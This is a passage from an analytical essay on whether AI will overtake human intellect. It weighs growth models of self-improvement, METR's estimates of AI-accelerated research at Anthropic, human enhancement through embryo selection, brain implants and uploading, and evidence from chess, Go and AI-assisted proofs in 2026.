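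Others defend a smaller claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI models can do, in ways that matter for safety. Much of the dispute is about how long growth must last. Under the Forum post, another reader asked why it had to be "sustained", since humans would lose their position as soon as machines passed them. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. That is a fair defence of Thorstad's definition, but the ability claim requires only that machines do most intellectual work better than people, so it could be true even if everything Thorstad says is right.

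### When does progress speed up?

A formula from the economics of growth shows where the two sides disagree. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI systems, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of a given quality. Then:

growth rate of *A* ∝ (research effort)^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. Duplicated work lowers λ, but λ can exceed 1 if researchers become better as well as more numerous. β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the progress that the same effort brings.

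If AI systems do all the research, effort grows in proportion to *A*, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table shows three cases with β = 1, and its unit of time is how long the first doubling takes.

| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for all doublings |
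|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20.2 | No limit |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 times the length of the first. No real quantity becomes infinite, so λ must fall or β must rise before then, but the formula doesn't indicate when. Bostrom's example is far more extreme than any row of the table. Once the machine does most of the work, the example corresponds to λ − β = 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

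Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find therefore doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, since β is positive even in the accelerating case. His own example of chips shows this. If the number of transistors per chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold. With λ = 1, that puts β at about 0.2, because three million to the power of 0.2 is roughly 20. If chips had designed their successors, with effort proportional to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated sharply. Thorstad can resist that conclusion only with his separate claim that more hardware doesn't bring proportionally more useful thought.

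Published estimates of the ratio of λ to β fall on both sides of 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), the economists who produced the figure for chip research, put β at about 3 for the United States economy as a whole, again with λ = 1, which would make each doubling take four times as long as the last. For software, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) used the history of the chess program Stockfish to estimate a ratio of slightly more than 0.8, which means progress would slow. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) put the ratio for AI software at about 1.2, which means progress would accelerate, but their range ran from 0.4 to 3.6. With a range that wide, the formula can't settle whether an explosion would happen, but it does show what someone would have to know to be confident either way.

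### Computing power as a brake

AI researchers, human or artificial, need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, research effort in the simplest economic model grows only as the square root of *A*, and progress accelerates only if half of λ exceeds β. In the case with λ = 1.2, progress no longer accelerates, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last.

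In that model, enough extra labour can still make up for any shortage of chips. If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, more labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. For example, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one input replaces the other) of 0.5, ten times as much labour multiplies research effort by only 1.8, and unlimited labour only doubles it.

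Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power replace each other easily. In their other model, which accounts for frontier experiments growing with the size of the largest models, they hardly replace each other at all. The data don't yet show whether limited computing power would slow self-improvement slightly or almost stop it. Whitfill and eight other economists later analysed several models of self-improvement in another paper. METR (2026) explains in a note on that paper that the practical motive is to learn whether to expect capabilities to accelerate.

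### Evidence from inside a laboratory

Pachocki expects AI systems increasingly to drive their own improvement. METR, an outside group, has looked for signs of this at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

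Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, which may not be twice as much progress in any other sense.

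METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers have to rely on METR's word, though METR took no payment from Anthropic, so they aren't relying on the company alone.

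In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. Each link now has some data behind it, whereas Good could only assert that a better machine would be a better designer.

#### From capability to research labour

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detail on this link. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies researchers produce more than twice as much, if the code is as good as before and standard economic assumptions hold, though some of Kwa's colleagues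 at METR disagree.

In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample, its framing, and METR's own finding that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

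The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, shows how hard progress becomes when little room for improvement is left. Its contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, most of them spent on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models start from the March 2026 record with a budget of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions. This result is consistent with ideas getting harder to find, although newer models might do better.

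Choosing what to research is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's proposal 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the models would be useful for catching mistakes but cannot yet replace the researcher.

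In a larger experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

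#### From labour to total effort

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate that models are improving twice as fast to how much extra labour that implies. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, their speed-up must be greater than the overall factor of two, and Cotra assumes a factor of two to three. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the faster pace has also used up easy ideas faster.

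Cotra notes that the result is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. That agreement is weak evidence, because such reports are unreliable and the result depends heavily on the assumed weights. If labour carried two-thirds of the weight instead of half, a 2.5-fold improvement in algorithms would need about 4 times as much labour instead of 6.3. Cotra's figures also imply that the brake on progress is already strong, since ten times the labour produces only twice the progress.

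Davidson thinks METR's finding rules out the strictest views about computing power, which hold that extra labour could never have doubled the pace. He is right if AI labour caused most of the acceleration, but outsiders can't check this. Shortages of computing power could still slow progress later, which he considers the most plausible form of the objection. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion too. Code review is already a bottleneck, since Claude produces code faster than Anthropic's staff can check it.

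#### From effort to capability

The returns to research effort are the hardest part to measure because effort was not the only thing that changed. Davidson notes that reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time, so some of the recent gains would have come without extra effort. Estimating λ and β for current AI research would require knowing how much effort each recent improvement took, and Anthropic keeps most of those records private.

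### A boost or an explosion?

METR's result doesn't show that λ exceeds β. Automating research gives a one-time increase in research effort, which speeds up progress even if ideas are getting harder to find too quickly for an explosion. Davidson therefore considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

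The difference matters less than it seems to, because a sceptic can be right that there will be no explosion and still be badly wrong about the next decade. In the slowing case, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1, if automation multiplies research effort by ten before effort starts to grow in step with *A*, progress at first runs 6.3 times as fast as before. It then slows, but it doesn't return to the old pace until *A* has grown 10,000-fold. This assumes that computing power for experiments keeps up. It also leaves open Thorstad's question of how much more intelligent a system becomes when its efficiency grows 10,000-fold.

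Forecasts of full automation have changed quickly. A February 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a simple model by Kwa in which AI does 99% of AI research by about 2032. In November, according to Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected something plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so careful forecasters have recently underestimated the speedup.

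Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is met when the pace roughly doubles, plausibly because of AI. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

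### Is there a mechanism?

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects this whole line of argument in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that many key innovations are missing. He argues that the laboratories avoid this problem by claiming that their models will solve it. Newport calls self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that people have used since the 1960s to discuss science-fiction scenarios without technical detail.

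This criticism of Good is accurate, since his 1965 argument doesn't explain how a machine would design a better one. It is less accurate about 2026, when AI systems write training code, make it faster, and propose and run experiments. Developers ordinarily improve models through these steps. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from them, and that ideas as big as the Transformer (the neural-network design behind current language models) arrive years apart.

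Newport's objection does weaken the argument that faster progress would lead to superintelligence. If machines far beyond human ability need several new ideas of that size, then automating the ordinary steps could help researchers reach the limits of present methods sooner without getting past them. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether today's methods can produce the necessary judgement. But Newport doesn't name the missing innovations, so nobody can check whether AI systems are getting closer to them.

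## Could people keep first place by enhancing themselves or merging with machines?

Many transhumanists accept that ordinary people will lose first place, but expect to have enhanced themselves by then. *Biointelligence Explosion*, a transhumanist manifesto, predicts genetically enhanced people who also have "neurochips" and interfaces between their minds and computers. Such enhancements would preserve humans' cognitive primacy only if they kept pace with AI and the enhanced beings still counted as human.

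### Choosing embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. Companies can read each embryo's DNA and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of the many genetic variants associated with a trait. Parents who want an intelligent child can choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), the screening costs up to $50,000 on top of the IVF, and the companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents.

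The best-known estimate of how much embryo selection could raise IQ comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They simulated ten million couples and assumed that the IQs of a couple's possible children vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports from their table that if a test could rank embryos perfectly, the best of ten would average 11.5 points more than one picked at random.

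Real tests are much worse. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryos from real people's genomes and scored them with the data then available. The top embryo of five, a typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5 points over the average, and the top embryo of ten gained about 3. A simple formula shows where the rest of the 11.5 points went:

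average gain = *k* × 15 × √(*R*² ÷ 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula divides by two because the genetic variance among siblings is only about half that among strangers. *k* is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo exceeds the average one, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Shulman and Bostrom's figure corresponds to an *R*² of 50%, while the score that Karavani and colleagues used had an *R*² of 4.3%. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates therefore comes from how well the score predicts IQ. Extra embryos help much less, since a thousand would give only about twice the gain from ten.

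Scores have improved since 2019. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis, estimates that scores of this kind could add at most about 6 points when parents choose from ten embryos. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for genetic enhancement, also gives about 6 points, and *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the gain from the company Herasight's predictor at 6 to 9. The agreement between a critic and an advocate makes the estimate more credible, but few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from, and some embryos fail to implant or miscarry. Using the best score of 2016, Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that such losses reduce the gain from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

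An average gain is also no guarantee for any one family. Karavani's team studied large families with grown children, and Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them. Height is much easier to predict than IQ. The fertility doctor Alex Polyakov expects a gain of "perhaps a few IQ points" and warns in *Want a tall, smart child?* (2026) that selecting for educational achievement might also raise the risk of bipolar disorder.

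For comparison, average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century without any selection, according to *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If every child gained the full 11.5 points, the number with an IQ above 145 would rise nearly tenfold. That could matter a great deal for science, but it would hardly raise the upper limit of human ability.

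Embryo selection is also slow. An embryo chosen today will turn 18 in 2045, when Kurzweil predicts the singularity will occur. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow more than fivefold during the pregnancy. Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects from embryo selection over fifty years. Anyone who relies on it to keep humans ahead must therefore also expect AI to stall, or governments to hold it back, for decades.

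Shulman and Bostrom described a faster method called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos and repeat. They thought each round might take six months or less, and estimated that ten rounds would add somewhat under 130 IQ points. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making sperm and eggs from stem cells. Even if that worked tomorrow, ten rounds would take up to five years at that pace, and the children would still have to grow up.

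It is also unclear what such gains would mean. Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* suggests that selection could produce IQs above 1,000, because breeders have changed some animal populations by up to 30 standard deviations. On the IQ scale, 30 standard deviations above average is only 550. The article concedes that such scores may be meaningless, because IQ ranks people against each other and no one has ever been at that level. It is still reasonable to think that many rounds of selection would produce people cleverer than anyone alive, because no living person has more than a fraction of the helpful variants.

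### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface would work on adults, so there would be no need to wait for enhanced children to grow up. Elon Musk has promoted his company Neuralink as a route to "symbiosis" with AI, arguing that people communicate with their machines too slowly when they use their thumbs and voices. Electrodes in the brain pick up the activity of nerve cells, and software learns which patterns go with which words or movements.

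Brain implants have produced impressive results for patients. In 2023 Sean Metzger and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, decoded the attempted speech of a woman who had lost her voice after a stroke, at 78 words a minute with about a quarter of the words wrong. The following year Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, whose implant decoded about 97% of his words correctly at around 32 words a minute. Justin Jude and colleagues (2025) had a paralysed man attempt to type on an imagined keyboard, and decoded about 22 words a minute. All three rates are well below the roughly 160 words a minute at which healthy people speak English.

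These devices read the commands that a brain sends to the mouth and fingers. A perfect version would let a patient talk as fast as everybody else, but healthy people can already do that. A little evidence for something more ambitious comes from a 2018 study by Robert Hampson and colleagues. They stimulated the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in people with epilepsy, using patterns recorded when the same people had remembered things successfully. The patients' scores on memory tests improved by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, so this may still be repair, and remembering pictures better is much less than reasoning better than a machine.

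Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, doubt that the connection between brain and computer is the problem. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimate that human behaviour runs at about ten bits a second. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each keystroke carries about one bit of information. They get similar figures for speaking, playing the video game StarCraft and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly everything. They conclude that Musk's brain would send a computer about ten bits a second however many electrodes he used, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

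Neuralink's own results fit this. In 2024 the company reported that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second and that its engineers reached about 10 with a mouse.

In a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves out most of what brains do. Keeping a body upright and coordinating dozens of muscles requires the brain to process information constantly, without conscious decisions. They are right about the brain as a whole, but keeping up with AI at mathematics would require faster deliberate thought, which is what Zheng and Meister measured.

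Another difficulty is that bits measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how good the choice is. A brilliant chess move and a blunder carry about the same number of bits. A brain could therefore do an enormous amount of work to produce each ten bits, and an interface that reached this work might carry far more information. No one knows how to read it, or how to send back a chain of reasoning that the brain could use without first thinking it through at its own speed. But the difference between the number of bits and the quality of a choice also weakens Musk's hope, since a faster connection would not improve the person's own thoughts.

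### Copying brains

Whole-brain emulation, or mind uploading, means running a copy of a scanned brain on a computer. If the copy thought as the original did, fast enough hardware would let it think faster than a biological brain can.

Brain scanning has made substantial progress. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and over 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

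Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. From the worm to the fly, the number of neurons in the largest complete map of an adult brain doubled about every 4.3 years. At that rate, a map of a human brain would follow in about 2107. This is a very poor forecast because it rests on only two data points. Software now does most of the tracing that people once did by hand, so the map could come decades earlier. But the estimate shows roughly how much faster mapping must become for uploading to matter in the same period as the AI forecasts.

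A wiring map is also incomplete. It shows which cells connect, but gives only a rough idea of how strong the connections are, and it doesn't record how they change with learning. It mostly omits the chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole circuits, such as those released in fear or hunger. Forty years after the worm's map appeared, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm can do. However, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a very simple model of the whole fly brain from its wiring and the likely type of signal each neuron sends, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. Wiring seems to be enough to explain some reflexes, but an upload would also need the memories and habits that make the copy a particular person.

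In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson worked out in detail the emulation economy he had sketched in IEEE Spectrum. He supposed that emulations, or "ems", become cheap before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, and then applied ordinary economics. Employers would make many copies of the few hundred most productive people. Because a new worker would cost only the price of the computer it ran on, competition would push wages down to about that price. Biological humans would live off their investments, if they had any. The era might last only a year or two, but an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as a thousand years or more.

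Most of Hanson's conclusions follow fairly directly once the copies are cheap, and he is open about the assumption they depend on. But the order of events he assumed now looks wrong. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. AI systems have since progressed much faster. If ems arrive at all, they will probably enter an economy that already has cheaper machine workers, and there may then be no reason to hire them.

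Even Hanson's scenario would be a strange way for humanity to keep first place, because copies of a few hundred people would hold it and everyone else would be retired.

### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil expects humans to merge with AI rather than compete with it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029. In the 2030s, he expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the outer layer involved in thinking, to remote computers. People would experience the extra capacity as their own thought, and their intelligence would grow a millionfold by 2045.

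The robots are the weakest part of Kurzweil's proposal. Current brain interfaces need surgery and record from at most a few thousand points. Kurzweil needs robots that can travel through capillaries, find the right neurons and exchange signals with them safely for years. In 2009 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas expected medical nanorobots "perhaps during the 2020s", a goal Adam Kirsch calls unlikely in *The End Is Only the Beginning*, published in The American Scholar. Superhuman AI might design such robots, but machines would then already have taken first place, and people would be trying to regain it.

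Suppose the robots work anyway. If a person's intelligence grows a millionfold while the brain stays the same, the brain does about a millionth of the thinking. If the brain has to approve each important step, it slows the whole system to something like Zheng and Meister's ten bits a second, and a machine without a human attached will outperform the combination. If it doesn't have to approve them, the machine part is doing the work alone. Either way, the human has not kept first place in the sense that people usually care about.

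One reply draws on *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so its contents are among his beliefs even though they are stored outside his skull. On this view, the share of thinking done by neurons is irrelevant. If the machine part is always available, and the person trusts it and uses it as readily as memory, its thoughts are the person's thoughts.

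This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only brain tissue can be part of a person, but it may not cover Kurzweil's case. Otto wrote the notebook himself, and it does nothing until he opens it. A system that forms its own plans and reaches conclusions he couldn't follow would be more like a very capable assistant whom Otto always believes, and people don't usually count an assistant's discoveries as the employer's thoughts. Clark and Chalmers also noted that Otto had consciously endorsed the information in his notebook in the past, though they were unsure whether this was necessary for it to count as his belief. A person with a millionth of the system's capacity could have endorsed almost none of the information in it.

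The reply also doesn't address how the combined system compares with other machines. On extended-mind theory, the system's achievements can belong to the person, but it doesn't follow that the brain improves them. If the same hardware does just as well after someone disconnects the brain, the person was contributing nothing to its ability. Kurzweil could say that the person would still supply the goals. That may matter a great deal, but people could also set the goals of a machine that they had never connected to their heads.

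## Where have machines already overtaken people, and what happened there?

People and machines have already competed directly in a few fields, so comparing them there doesn't require a forecast. Chess has the longest record, which includes games played by teams of a person and a machine.

### Chess and Go

Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 left some doubt about who was stronger, because the score was only 3½ to 2½ and IBM declined a rematch. The best human players drew several matches with other programs in 2002 and 2003. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a program anyone could buy, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, and top players have largely avoided serious matches on equal terms since. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the best programs are now rated above 3600. A gap of that size would mean odds of about sixty to one in the program's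 favor, though the comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.

People remained useful for longer as partners. In 1998 Kasparov played the first match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers to examine the right positions more deeply. But as programs improved, they made fewer mistakes for a human partner to catch. By 2017 an unaided program could win such a tournament. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, strong opponents now draw nearly every game. Human-computer teams kept an advantage over programs alone for somewhere between ten and twenty years, depending on when one considers the gradual decline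 to have ended.

Go programs improved much faster. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, first beat a professional in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying human games and won 100–0 against the version Lee had faced. Progress was so fast that people and programs had hardly any time to work as partners.

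People still play both chess and Go. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, after a boom driven more by the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* than by computers. Spectators still mostly follow human players, even though programs play better chess. Some players did lose heart. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

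Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, according to Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. The study covered more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference meant a better human decision. After superhuman programs appeared, moves that nobody had played before also became more common and were more likely to be good than before.

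The study compares play in different periods, so it is stronger evidence of when play improved than of why. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, since professionals now study openings with programs. Still, the study is good evidence that people don't necessarily stop thinking about a subject once a machine is better at it. Professional Go players have a strong reason to keep thinking, because they must play without help.

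### Mathematics in 2026

Chess and Go have fixed rules and little use beyond the games themselves, whereas mathematicians choose their own problems and other sciences depend on some of the answers. During 2026, AI systems produced several of the most important results in mathematics, with widely varying amounts of human help.

In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a 129-page proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the researcher Tianyi Peng wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11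 days, working largely on its own.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a human project with the same goal since 2024. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he congratulates Anthropic and explains that Claude followed a 1995 exposition of the proof by Wiles and Richard Taylor. People had therefore supplied the main ideas, which Claude translated along with large areas of background theory that the proof depends on. Six months earlier, Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, had estimated that translating a proof into such a language typically takes five to ten times as long as writing it.

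The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test, because nobody had a proof to translate. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating that number is wrong by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a trillion is a million.

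On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reported that the developers of Lean and its mathematical library had full confidence in the proof. Experts had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

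Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved an easier version of the hypothesis, for objects called function fields. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses functions that have repeated zeros at the same point, which mathematicians can detect by differentiating the functions. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method had no obvious counterpart for the original problem.

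Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a toy version, and he guided the work to a full setting that resembled the toy one. To imitate the repeated zeros, the proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed the chain's length, √X steps for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such moments and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers less than six weeks, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November.

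Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason for some caution about this account, though not about the proof. Other evidence also suggests that his part mattered. Claude had earlier tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, but found a partial result about the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, and Alpöge and a colleague examined them. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the Riemann proof also seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, and that most of them came from a single prompt.

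The most famous result therefore came from a partnership, while machines working nearly alone produced many less famous ones. Mathematicians like Alpöge could remain useful partners for another decade or more if mathematics follows chess, but the period of partnership may be almost over if it follows Go. Neither game is a close match, because no rule of mathematics determines which theorems are worth proving.

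### Is an answer a solution?

The same day, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them. First was a proof, which people can read, that the equations for an ideal fluid can break down in finite time. Second was a proof of the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its strategy is broadly clear, but it still needs a properly written paper. The Riemann proof came last. Alpöge described its outline, but one expert told Quanta Magazine that the description "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

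The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *After Math* (2026) that AI has not really solved a problem until people understand the solution. They wrote in September, after OpenAI had announced its own solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and one of the mathematicians involved had called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". They distinguish two meanings of "proof". A logical proof is a series of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to come together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

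They are right that something is missing, and its absence has practical consequences. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. But humans still don't have the lead, since before November they had neither kind of proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI-assisted work can also be intelligible, as in the proof about ideal fluids, which three people wrote with heavy AI assistance.

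De Toffoli and Duede also argue that mathematicians do much more than solve problems, since they invent concepts, ask new questions, connect distant areas and teach. This is a good reason not to infer from a few famous theorems that machines do mathematics better than people. But it is not evidence that people are better at the other activities, which are much harder to score.

Klowden and Tao regard AI as the latest in a long line of tools for creating and sharing ideas, and argue that its development should remain centred on people. They think AI matters but do not expect it to replace mathematicians. They accept that the same system can beat experts on a hard problem and output the claim that all odd numbers are prime. They also note that people stopped treating chess as a good measure of intelligence once programs won, and ask whether definitions of creativity and understanding will have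 to change too.

In March, Klowden and Tao wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a fully autonomous AI, but that AI might soon greatly assist the people working on them. Alpöge's proof fits this well, though "tool" may no longer be the right word for a system that proposes steps its user would not have thought of. Klowden and Tao left open whether AI would become an assistant, a co-author or an independent creator, and companies have since given different answers. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI now publishes mathematical results without naming any human authors, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists people. Thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that credit and responsibility belong to humans.

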